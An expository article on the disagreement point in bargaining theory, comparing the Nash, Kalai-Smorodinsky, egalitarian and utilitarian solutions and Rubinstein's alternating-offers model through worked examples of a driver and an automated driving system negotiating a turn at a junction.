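# Disagreement points in bargaining and in joint human-machine tasks

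## The bargaining problem and its disagreement point

A disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two parties receive if they fail to reach an agreement. The term comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory about two parties who can both gain from acting together but want different terms. Most of the theory's solutions measure each party's gain from the disagreement point, so moving the point usually changes what each party gets. Economists developed the theory for trade and wage disputes. Engineers have since applied it to machines that share decisions with people, where the disagreement point is often unclear.

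Suppose a driver and a driving system can both steer a car as it approaches a junction. The driver wants to turn left, but the system ranks the right turn higher, perhaps because other cars have reported a jam on the left. If neither gives way, the car may run straight on past both turns, brake to a halt, or go wherever the two opposed steering forces push it. Rothfuß (2022) examines such disputes over manoeuvres in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis in control engineering. He wants the driver and the automation (here, the driving system) to settle them as equals, but concedes that two equals may reach no agreement if both are unyielding.

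### The feasible set and the point d

Bargaining theory describes such a situation with a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set, all pairs of payoffs that the two parties can reach by agreement, and d is the disagreement point. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives the conditions for a situation to count as bargaining: both parties can benefit from an agreement, they have conflicting interests over which agreement to make, and nobody can impose an agreement on a party that does not approve it. The result then depends only on S and d. Who spoke first, or who got their way at the last junction, matters only if it changes S or d.

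Suppose that at the junction, turning left is worth 10 to the driver and 2 to the system, and turning right is worth 4 to the driver and 8 to the system. If they do not agree, the car carries straight on, which is worth 3 to each, so d = (3, 3). They could also agree to choose at random, and an even chance of left or right is worth 7 to the driver and 5 to the system on average. They can reach every point on the line between the two turns by varying the odds. Lotteries that include driving straight on fill in the triangle below that line. This is the usual reason for taking S to be convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Narahari also takes S to be closed, so that it includes its edge, and rules out unlimited gains over d.

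Convexity is an idealisation here, since few drivers would choose a turn by lottery. Rothfuß instead assumes a short list of separate options, and suggests four as a reasonable number because people can attend to about four things at once. With so few options and no lotteries, there may be no compromise between turning left and turning right.

An agreement is efficient when no other feasible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other. In the example, agreeing to drive straight on would be inefficient because an even chance of turning left or right is better for both. Turning left, turning right, and every mixture of the two are efficient.

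Besides efficiency, the theory requires that neither party end up below its payoff at d, since either can refuse an agreement and get that payoff. Turning left with certainty is efficient but fails this requirement, because it gives the system 2 and disagreement would give it 3. The probability of turning left can therefore be at most five in six, at which the payoffs are 9 and 3. The parties still have to bargain over the outcomes between that point and a certain right turn, at which the payoffs are 4 and 8, and different solutions select different points in this range.

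### Why "gain" needs a disagreement point

The mathematician John Nash gave the problem this form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where he set out to determine how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had found such values only for two-person games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. An opportunity has value only in comparison with not having it, so Nash singled out the prospect of "no cooperation between the bargainers", which d represents.

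His second reason comes from how utility works. Utility in this theory is a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Preferred outcomes have higher utilities, and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the constructed example, the driver values left at 10, right at 4 and straight on at 3, so the driver would be indifferent between a certain right turn and a gamble with a one-in-seven chance of going left and a six-in-seven chance of going straight on.

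A person's preferences don't determine the unit or zero of their utility scale. If u is a correct utility function for someone, then so is au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both correct scales of temperature. Doubling the driver's numbers and adding 100 changes left from 10 to 120, right from 4 to 108 and straight on from 3 to 106, but the driver's preferences stay the same. So "the right turn gives the driver 4" is uninformative by itself, and so is "the driver ends up above zero", because whoever wrote down the scale chose its unit and zero.

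A gain is a party's payoff from an agreement minus its payoff at d, and the subtraction removes the arbitrary zero:

(au + b) − (ad + b) = a(u − d)

where d is here the one party's own payoff at the disagreement point. On the first scale the driver gains 7 from left and 1 from right; on the second, 14 and 2. Left remains seven times as large a gain as right, whichever scale one uses. Without d there is nothing to subtract and the word "gain" has no meaning.

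The unit a is still arbitrary and may differ between the parties. The even chance of left or right gives the driver a gain of 4 and the system a gain of 2, but this does not show that the driver benefits more. Nash made this subtraction unnecessary by choosing utility functions that assign zero to no cooperation for both people, so the disagreement point in his article is the origin of the graph. Later treatments such as Narahari's write the disagreement point separately, which makes it easier to examine what happens when it moves.

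In Nash's example, Bill and Jack want to barter and have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth a total of 12 to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth a total of 6 to him. If they cannot agree, each keeps what he brought, so the disagreement point is d = (12, 6). In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets everything but the hat in return. Bill then holds goods worth 24 to him and Jack holds goods worth 11 to him, so their gains are 12 and 5. Nash notes that the two utility functions are arbitrary, so these figures do not show that Bill gained more than Jack.

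### One outcome for two parties

The meaning of disagreement is clear for Bill and Jack because Nash limits himself at the start to the simpler case in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

The junction does not fit the simpler case because driving is a joint task, meaning a task whose outcome depends on both a person and an automated system and is common to both. Unlike Bill and Jack, who can keep the whip and the pen respectively, the driver and the system cannot go in different directions. Both payoffs depend on where the car goes, so even a driver who merely holds the wheel straight changes the system's payoff.

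The best-known joint tasks are physical. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) defines the engineering term *shared control* as a person and an automated system carrying out a single task through a single input, such as a steering wheel. Each senses the other's action as a force. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) add the examples of a table that a person and a robot carry together and a joystick that pushes back.

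The two partners can also disagree about which option to carry out. Rothfuß divides a task into four levels: listing the possible manoeuvres, choosing one, planning the path, and moving the controls. The disagreement over left and right belongs to the second level, where the driver and the automation each evaluate the options, form a preference, and exchange proposals until they settle on one. This looks much more like bargaining in Nash's sense, because each party can accept or refuse offers. There is also a deadline, which at a junction comes from the road. Rothfuß requires some such pressure to agree in any model of the process, and one of the ways he proposes to represent it is to make the payoffs depend on disagreement. Such a model has to assign a value to failing to agree, as d does in Nash's theory.

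Not every dispute over an option is a bargaining problem. Rothfuß points out that if two partners have the same goal, can exchange all they know and reason equally well from it, they will make the same choice and have nothing to negotiate. A driver and a navigation system that both want the shortest travel time would then pick the same route. Some conflicts at the junction will look like differences of interest but come from differences of information. These become hard to settle when there is too much to communicate in the time left. The driver cannot absorb everything the car has received about traffic ahead, and the car's sensors may miss something the driver can see. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, but Rothfuß's assumption that each partner has incomplete information about the other is surely closer to the truth in a moving car.

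### What a machine's utility is

The constructed example gave the driving system payoffs of 2, 8 and 3, as if it were a person like Jack. Game theory allows this because a party is anything whose choices can be described by a payoff function. Nash observed in later work that the players in practical game theory can be corporations or states, and a corporation does not have tastes in the way Jack does.

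A machine's utility function comes from its designer. In the automated negotiators that Rothfuß describes, an engineer programs all three components: a utility function for evaluating offers, a rule for accepting them and a rule for making them. He contrasts these negotiators with the independent players of game theory, such as people, whom no system designer can influence. A joint human-machine task includes participants of both kinds.

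When a machine learns its behaviour, the designer sets rewards instead of writing the rules. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) examines the effect of rewards in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Without intervention, the learning programs came to defect with high probability. When another program gave them extra rewards and punishments, they learned to cooperate, and in some of the games they kept cooperating after the extra rewards stopped. Training gives the designer less control than programming does, since the behaviour is whatever the rewards happen to produce, but in both cases the numbers come from outside the machine.

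A payoff of 3 for driving straight on means that the system's objective ranks this outcome above a left turn, at 2, and below a right turn, at 8. This ranking does not imply that the system would be disappointed or that it has an interest anyone ought to respect. If the system gets a low payoff from the bargain, any real loss falls on the people its objective is supposed to serve. They may be other road users, or the driver, whose safety may count for more in the system's objective than it does for the driver at that moment.

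The designer can also choose the system's payoff at the disagreement point. Shifting or stretching the system's whole scale changes nothing, for the same reason as with the driver, but changing only the disagreement payoff does affect the bargain. If the designer raises the system's payoff for driving straight on from 3 to 7 and leaves the payoffs for the two turns as they were, the highest probability of a left turn that keeps the system at or above d falls from five in six to one in six, even though the driver's preferences, the road and the possible turns are the same. A person's payoff at d is a fact about that person's preferences, even if it is hard to find out, whereas the machine's is partly a design decision that favours somebody.

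### Advice and prediction

Nash's theory can serve as advice on a fair division or as a prediction of what bargainers will do, and his article uses it both ways. He calls a solution the amount of satisfaction each person "should expect to get", and three pages later he speaks of "fair bargains". The two readings coincide under his idealising assumptions that the bargainers are highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed about each other's preferences. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), an early RAND paper with the same title as the 1953 article, derives a solution in two ways. The first states general properties that a solution should have and deduces that only one outcome has them. The second models the negotiation as a game in which the players choose their moves separately.

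The readings require different evidence and give d different roles. Someone who uses the theory as an arbitrator has to defend both the properties and the choice of d as a reasonable starting point. If going straight on means an hour's detour for the driver, an arbitrator might well ask why the driver should bargain from there. A forecaster doesn't need d to be fair, but does need to know what the car will actually do when talks fail and whether the driver knows it too.

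The theory is less suited to predicting how drivers behave. Rothfuß reviews experiments on how far people think ahead about one another's choices. A level 0 player chooses at random, a level 1 player assumes that the others are at level 0, and so on. The results he cites put most people at level 1 or 2, and at most at level 3. He therefore models the partners as boundedly rational, and he tested his models of how people make concessions in a study with human participants before building an automation on them.

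## How bargaining solutions depend on the disagreement point

At the junction, a range of agreements was both efficient and acceptable to the driver and the driving system. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one agreement for each pair (S, d). The best known, Nash's solution, selects (6, 6), a left turn with probability one in three. If the designer raises the system's payoff from 3 to 7 for driving straight on, Nash's solution becomes (4, 8), a right turn with certainty.

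Other solutions react differently to such a change, as a constructed example with rounder numbers shows. A person and a machine can reach any pair of nonnegative payoffs that sum to at most 10, but the machine's payoff is capped at 6. The cap might exist because the machine's payoff stops rising once it has met a target. The table gives the agreements that three solutions select at three disagreement points, with the person's payoff first in each pair.

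| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 5) | (6.25, 3.75) | (5, 5) |
| (4, 0) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| (0, 4) | (4, 6) | (4.5, 5.5) | (2, 6) |

### Nash's solution

Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains:

maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) over all x in S with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs of the person and the machine. Each party's gain is measured from its payoff at the disagreement point, and neither may receive less than that payoff. At d = (0, 0) there are 10 units to gain, and each party gets 5 because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. At (4, 0) only 6 units remain to be gained, so each party gains 3 and the payoffs are (7, 3). At (0, 4) there are also 6 units to gain, but dividing them equally would give the machine 7, which is above its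 cap of 6. The largest product available is then 4 × 2, at payoffs of (4, 6).

Nash did not start from the product. He started from properties that a solution should have, known as axioms, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four from which the product follows:

- Efficiency: the agreement is efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal payoffs.
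- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of a party's utility scale does not change the actual agreement.
- Contraction independence: if S shrinks but still contains the selected agreement, and d stays put, the solution still selects that agreement.

Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Narahari adds a fifth, that neither party gets less than it would at the disagreement point d. Kıbrıs includes this condition in the formula instead.

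The proof uses the disagreement point in its first step, where scale invariance lets us choose the two utility scales so that d is (0, 0) and Nash's agreement is (1, 1). No point of S can then lie above the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would also be feasible, and the product of its utilities would be greater than 1. We can therefore enlarge S to a symmetric set that has this line as its upper edge. Symmetry and efficiency require the choice of (1, 1) in the larger set. Since (1, 1) is also feasible in S, contraction independence makes it the choice there too. Any rule with the four properties must therefore agree with Nash's.

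Dropping the symmetry axiom gives a family of weighted solutions that maximise (x₁ − d₁)ᵖ(x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ, where p is the person's bargaining power. In the example, the agreement is (7, 3) if p = 0.7 and the disagreement point is (0, 0). It is also (7, 3) if the two have equal power (p = 0.5) and the disagreement point is (4, 0). Someone who sees only the agreement therefore cannot tell whether the person had more power or a better fallback.

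### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Contraction independence is the most criticised axiom. Thomson (2022), in the survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself had some misgivings about it in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can be biased in favour of one party. The cap in the example removes every agreement that gives the machine more than 6. The machine's highest possible payoff drops from 10 to 6, but Nash's solution at d = (0, 0) stays at (5, 5).

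Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution in 1975 that takes such hopes into account. A party's aspiration, aᵢ, is the highest payoff it could get from an agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than at d. The solution is the highest feasible point at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the aspirations are 10 and 6, and each party gets 62.5 per cent of its aspiration, which gives (6.25, 3.75). Removing the cap would raise the machine's aspiration to 10 and change the solution to (5, 5).

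The disagreement point has a larger role in this formula than in Nash's because it also determines the aspirations. At (0, 4) the person must leave the machine at least 4, so the person's aspiration is 6, not 10. The largest possible gains are 6 for the person and 2 for the machine. The solution gives each party three quarters of its largest possible gain, which results in (4.5, 5.5). Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose if S grows without changing the other party's aspiration.

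The egalitarian solution belongs to a family that Kalai (1977) introduced in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, in which the parties' gains stand in a ratio fixed in advance. With a ratio of one to one, the solution is the highest feasible point at which

x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂

One can find it by starting at d and raising both payoffs at the same rate until they reach the boundary of S. From (0, 4), this path meets the cap at (2, 6). The agreement there is inefficient, because the person could get 2 more without reducing the machine's payoff. It satisfies only the weaker condition that no other feasible agreement is better for both parties.

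In return, the egalitarian solution offers strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when S grows. Suppose, with d still at (0, 4), that the machine's cap rises from 6 to 7. This adds agreements and removes none. Nash's solution moves from (4, 6) to (3, 7) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from (4.5, 5.5) to (4, 6), so the person is worse off under both. The egalitarian solution moves from (2, 6) to (3, 7), and both parties gain.

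A lexicographic version of the egalitarian solution avoids the waste by raising the person's payoff alone once the machine has reached its cap. It gives (4, 6) at the old cap and (3, 7) at the new one, so the person loses here too. Kıbrıs reports Kalai's result that the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and independence of each scale's zero.

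### The sum of payoffs

The utilitarian solution maximises x₁ + x₂ without using d, so it can be applied to a joint task whose disagreement point nobody can define. Kıbrıs points out, however, that the resulting agreement can leave a party with less than it would get by refusing. The usual fix is to consider only agreements that give both parties at least their disagreement payoffs, which reintroduces d as a constraint.

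In the example, every efficient agreement sums to 10, so the utilitarian solution ranks them all equally. Giving one party's payoffs more weight breaks the tie. If an arbitrator counts each of the machine's units as half a unit, the weighted sum is largest at (10, 0). If each party must also get at least its disagreement payoff, the largest weighted sum is at (6, 4) when d = (0, 4) and at (7, 3) when d = (0, 3). In both cases the machine gets exactly its disagreement payoff and no share of the gains. The other solutions give each party a share of the gains on top of its disagreement payoff, whereas under the constrained sum that payoff matters only if the party would otherwise get less.

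### Moving the disagreement point

To find out which solution describes actual bargainers, an observer needs data in which the disagreement point d varies. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, considered bargaining over money by parties whose utility functions the observer does not know. If d is the same in every observation and the same for both parties, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions are compatible with the same data. All three require only that the parties' amounts rise and fall together from one observation to the next. Records of many agreements between drivers and cars, all with one symmetric fallback, would probably not distinguish the solutions either. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, suggest that d is easier to change in an experiment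 than the feasible set.

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under the best-known solutions, a party does not lose when its disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, explains that the party should not lose because a better fallback strengthens its position. When the person's disagreement payoff in the example rises from 0 to 4, the person's agreed payoff rises from 5 to 7 under the Nash and egalitarian solutions and from 6.25 to 7 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The same rise for the machine raises its agreed payoff from 5 to 6 under the Nash and egalitarian solutions and from 3.75 to 5.5 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

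Thomson also examined a stronger requirement, that only the party whose fallback improves should gain, and found that the solutions do not generally meet it. In groups of three or more, one party's improved fallback can benefit a second party at the expense of a third. This problem does not arise between two parties who reach efficient agreements, because they cannot both gain.

How much a solution changes when d changes depends on the shape of S as well as on d. If the person's disagreement payoff stays at 0 and the machine's rises from 0 to 2, each extra unit moves half a unit from the person to the machine under Nash's solution, until the agreement reaches the corner at (4, 6). Increases beyond 2 have no effect. The egalitarian solution is also at (4, 6) when the machine's disagreement payoff is 2, but a further rise to 4 moves it to (2, 6), so the person loses 2 and the machine gains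 nothing. Under the egalitarian solution, a designer who raises the machine's disagreement payoff above 2 therefore only reduces the total payoff.

Nash's agreement does not change if d moves in a straight line towards it. When d is (0, 0), the agreement is (5, 5), and it is still (5, 5) when d is (2, 2) or (4, 4). When d is (4, 0), the agreement is (7, 3), and it is still (7, 3) when d has moved halfway there, to (5.5, 1.5).

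Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gains at Nash's agreement. The curve of points with the same product of gains has slope −g₂/g₁ there and touches the edge of S without crossing it. Moving d halfway to the agreement halves both gains, so the ratio g₂/g₁ and the slope stay the same. The new curve touches S at the same point, and the agreement doesn't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property because the aspirations change when d moves. The solution is (6.25, 3.75) when d is (0, 0), but about (5.86, 4.14) when d moves halfway to (6.25, 3.75).

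Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, used the property as an axiom and derived Nash's solution mainly from axioms about changes in d. They did not need contraction independence, so someone who doubts that axiom can still arrive at Nash's solution. The egalitarian solution also has the property, so the property alone does not single out Nash's. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines it with a stricter monotonicity axiom, which requires a party's payoff to fall whenever another party's disagreement payoff rises, and derives the weighted egalitarian solutions. Nash's solution violates the stricter axiom at corners such as (4, 6), where the person's payoff stays at 4 when the machine's disagreement payoff rises.

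A failed negotiation can become much less harmful to both parties without changing the agreement. If d moves from (0, 0) to (4, 4), each party's loss from disagreement falls from 5 to 1, but Nash's solution stays at (5, 5). An even chance that an arbitrator would impose the Nash agreement after talks fail also reduces the loss without changing the solution, because it moves d halfway toward that agreement. The solution changes when an improvement in the disagreement point favours one party by more than its share of the gains.

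### Units that cannot be compared

If the designer doubles every number in the machine's utility function, including its disagreement payoff, the machine's preferences don't change. With d at (0, 0), Nash's solution still selects the agreement that was worth (5, 5) on the old scales, and Kalai-Smorodinsky still selects the one that was worth (6.25, 3.75). Neither solution depends on the units, because doubling one party's gains doubles the product of gains for every agreement and leaves each gain the same fraction of that party's maximum gain.

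The egalitarian solution does change, moving to about (6.67, 3.33) on the old scales, because equal gains on the new scales require the person to gain two units for every old unit the machine gains. The utilitarian solution moves the other way, to (4, 6) on the old scales, because the machine's payoffs now count double in the sum. Changing the zero of the machine's scale would not affect any of these solutions, provided d moved with it.

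Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this difference to two views of what utility numbers mean. For the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, they only represent preferences. For the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, they measure something concrete, such as how much a party would be willing to pay. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* reports the usual view that a solution makes no comparison between the parties' utilities if it is unaffected by rescaling each party's utility separately.

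Utilities are harder to compare between a person and a machine than between two people, who at least resemble one another, because the unit of a machine's utility function is often a programming convention. If an engineer multiplies the function by ten for numerical convenience, the egalitarian solution can give the machine less even though nothing has changed about the driver, the road or the people the machine serves. Kalai's proportional solutions make the comparison explicit by fixing a ratio of gains, which acts as an exchange rate between the two scales. Sometimes a rate is defensible. For example, if the driver's payoffs are minutes saved and the system's are minutes saved by other road users, equal gains have a clear meaning. Without such a common measure, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are safer.

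Although the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are independent of units, they still depend on other design choices. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff rate between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is one minus the rate, the country's is the rate, and both get zero if accession fails. Both solutions set the tariff at one half. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the rate, it still prefers higher tariffs but is more averse to gambles. The tariff then falls to one third under Nash's solution and to 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, so the country does worse under both.

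Kıbrıs cites Crawford and Varian's 1979 result that, under Nash's solution, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse version of its preferences, whatever the other declares. A person who does this is misreporting, but a designer can build a machine whose objective really is risk-neutral. That may be a sensible choice for other reasons, but it also improves the machine's bargaining result against a cautious driver.

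### An uncertain disagreement point

The partners may not know what will happen if they fail to agree. In the example, suppose the disagreement point will be either (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability one half. They can settle now using the average, (2, 2), or settle once they know which it is.

| Solution | Settle now | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 5) | (5.5, 4.5) |
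| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5.6, 4.4) | (5.75, 4.25) |
| Egalitarian | (5, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) |

Under Nash's solution, the person does better by waiting and the machine does better by settling now, so two parties who accept the same rule for dividing gains can still differ over when to apply it. The dispute arises because the cap prevents the machine from fully using a strong fallback, while the person can fully use one. Without the cap, Nash's solution at (0, 4) would be (3, 7), the average after waiting would be (5, 5), and timing would not matter.

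Early talks cannot easily resolve this difference. If the person refuses to settle now, the parties wait, which gives them (5.5, 4.5) on average. This expected result is in effect the disagreement point for the earlier negotiation. Because it already sums to 10, no feasible agreement improves on it for both parties.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) and two companion articles from the same year examined what follows if a solution must avoid such disputes. The main condition is disagreement point concavity, which Bossert and Peters explain as requiring every party to weakly prefer settling at once on expected payoffs to waiting until the uncertainty is over. The table shows that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions violate this condition.

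The egalitarian solution always satisfies it. Suppose each party would gain s over one possible disagreement point and t over the other. Because S is convex, the halfway point between the two resulting agreements is feasible, and it gives each party a gain of (s + t)/2 over the average disagreement point. Settling now therefore gives both parties at least as much as they can expect from waiting. In the example, each would gain 3 by settling now, compared with an average of 2.5 (either 3 or 2) by waiting. This advantage arises partly because the egalitarian solution can select inefficient agreements, and waiting risks one of them, (2, 6).

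Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterised a wider family, the linear solutions. It includes the Nash, egalitarian and lexicographic egalitarian solutions and a variant of Kalai-Smorodinsky by Kalai and Rosenthal. The variant takes each party's highest payoff anywhere in S as that party's aspiration, so the aspirations no longer depend on d. In the example, it gives (6, 4) whether the parties settle now or wait, which removes the dispute over timing. However, it lets payoffs that the other party would never accept influence the division.

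All these comparisons require probabilities, which the parties may not have. Bossert and Peters assume instead that the parties know only that d is one of two points, and that each party judges a solution by the smaller of its two possible gains. A solution is then inefficient if some other pair of agreements, one for each disagreement point, would raise every party's smaller gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is inefficient in this sense in the example. It gives the person gains of 3 and 4.5 and the machine gains of 3 and 1.5, so the smaller gains are 3 for the person and 1.5 for the machine. If the parties agreed on (7.5, 2.5) when d is (4, 0) and on (4.25, 5.75) when d is (0, 4), the smaller gains would be 3.5 and 1.75.

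Bossert and Peters prove that the solutions that pass are those that, for a given S, follow one rising path from d to the efficient edge, wherever d is. Kalai's proportional solutions are the simplest case, with a straight path. The theorem assumes that S has no flat stretches like the machine's cap, where the egalitarian path can end at an inefficient point. The criterion is also based only on gains, but a driver who cares about where the car ends up may prefer a small gain from a good fallback to a large gain from a bad one.

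## Impasse, breakdown and outside options

In the junction example, the disagreement point was a single pair of payoffs, (3, 3), because negotiation could fail in only one way, with the car driving straight on. Real negotiations can fail in several ways. The driver and the driving system might pull over and keep exchanging proposals, a lorry might block both turns before they settle, or the driver might switch the system off and finish the trip alone.

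Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish three kinds of payoff in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of models that describe negotiation move by move. Impasse payoffs are what the parties receive while they go on disagreeing. Breakdown payoffs are what they receive if a chance event ends the talks. An outside option is what a party can obtain by leaving the negotiation for good. Economists have used all three as the disagreement point, and Nash's axioms do not settle which is right because they leave out the negotiating procedure.

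### The alternating-offers model

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied such a procedure. Two parties have to divide a fixed sum, and they take turns to propose a division. In a constructed example, a person and a machine divide 10:

1. The person proposes a division.
2. The machine accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, one period passes and the machine makes a counter-proposal, which the person accepts or refuses.
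4. They continue in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. If neither ever accepts, both get nothing.

A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.9 for both parties.

Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This excludes bluffs, such as a threat by the person never to accept less than 9. If the machine offered 8.9, the person would do better to take it than to wait a period for 9, which would then be worth only 8.1.

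To find the equilibrium, let x be what a party gets when it is its turn to propose. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more:

x = 10 − δx, so x = 10/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the person proposes to keep 5.26 and give the machine 4.74, and the machine accepts at once. With δ = 0.99, the shares are 5.03 and 4.97. As the rounds become shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches (5, 5).

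A short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton shows that no other division is possible. Let M be the most and m the least that the first proposer can get in any equilibrium. A responder who refuses can get at most M one period later, so the responder accepts any offer above δM, and the proposer gets at least 10 − δM. The responder can get at least δm by refusing, so the proposer gets at most 10 − δm. Therefore, M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

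The more patient party gets a larger share in this model. If the parties discount the future at different rates, ρ₁ and ρ₂, and the rounds are very short, the first party's share of the sum is ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). A machine that discounts at a tenth of the person's rate would get about 9.1 of the 10. The designer therefore also affects the bargain by choosing the machine's discount rate. The split is even more lopsided if each party pays a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. Rubinstein proved that a first proposer with the lower cost then gets the whole sum, however small the difference in costs.

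The model's single prediction also depends on the sum being finely divisible. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar divisible only into whole cents. If the discount factors are equal and above 0.99, every division of the dollar is an equilibrium outcome, because a party loses more by giving up another cent than by waiting another round. A driver and a car that choose among four manoeuvres have far fewer options, so the model may well not predict a single outcome for their dispute.

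### Which payoff takes the place of d

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected alternating offers to Nash's solution by comparing two versions of the model. In one, the parties want to settle because they dislike delay; in the other, because a refusal might end the talks. Each version has a single equilibrium, and its outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the two versions need different disagreement points.

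If the parties settle to avoid delay, their impasse payoffs serve as d. In the example both payoffs are zero, and Nash's solution with d = (0, 0) is (5, 5), the same division the alternating offers led to. Impasse payoffs can also be above zero. In the 1989 survey's example of a strike, d is what the workers and the firm each receive while the strike continues. Suppose the person and the machine are bargaining over a stream of 10 an hour, and the person receives 3 an hour while the dispute lasts. The person then loses less by refusing, and the agreement approaches 6.5 for the person and 3.5 for the machine.

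In the version with a risk of breakdown, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal ends the talks with probability p, and both then receive their breakdown payoffs, which are d in this version. If these are 3 for the person and 0 for the machine, the parties together have 7 to gain over breakdown. Waiting a round multiplies each party's prospective gain by 1 − p, just as it multiplied the whole payoff by δ before, so the proposer's gain is 7/(2 − p). When p is small, both gain about 3.5, and the person again ends up with about 6.5.

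Delay and risk can also operate together. Suppose breakdown occurs at a rate λ and would give party i a payoff of bᵢ, while the impasse itself pays nothing. With very short rounds, the right disagreement payoff is what the party would expect from never agreeing:

dᵢ = λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ)

If the person's breakdown payoff is 3 and the breakdown rate λ equals both parties' discount rate, the person's disagreement payoff is 1.5 and the agreement gives the person 5.75. If λ is nine times as high, the disagreement payoff rises to 2.7 and the agreed payoff to 6.35. A good breakdown payoff does little to raise the agreed payoff if breakdown is unlikely soon.

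Whether (3, 3) is the right choice of d at the junction therefore depends on what puts the partners under pressure. If they argue while the car is moving and may miss both turns at any moment, driving straight on is the breakdown outcome and d should be (3, 3). If the car has pulled over and the turns will stay open, the bargain depends on how much each partner loses by waiting at the roadside. The payoffs from driving straight on would then affect the bargain only if one of the partners could choose to drive on.

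### Outside options as floors

A party can choose whether to take an outside option but not whether a breakdown occurs. Suppose the person in the original example, where the parties lose from delay and get nothing from an impasse, can refuse an offer and leave for good with 3. The usual practice in economics was to use this 3 as the person's disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. That leaves 7 to divide equally, so the person would get 3 plus 3.5, or 6.5.

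In the alternating-offers model, by contrast, the option to leave does not change what the person gets. A person who refuses an offer can leave with 3 or stay and get about 5. Staying is better, so a threat to leave gives the machine no reason to offer more, and the person still gets about 5.

With an outside option of 6, the person's threat to leave is credible because staying would give them only 5. The machine has to offer 6, and it does because keeping 4 is better than losing the deal. It doesn't have to offer more, since the person has no better option. If the 6 were d, the person would get 8, which is 6 plus half of the remaining 4. An outside option therefore sets a minimum for a party's payoff and has no effect when the party would get more than that anyway.

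The table shows what the person gets from the agreement when the same payoff has different roles. The rounds are short, both parties are equally patient, and the machine's corresponding payoff is 0.

| Role of the person's payoff | Payoff of 3 | Payoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Received while the dispute lasts, when delay is the pressure to settle | 6.5 | 8 |
| Received if chance ends the talks, when that risk is the pressure to settle | 6.5 | 8 |
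| Available by leaving for good | 5 | 6 |

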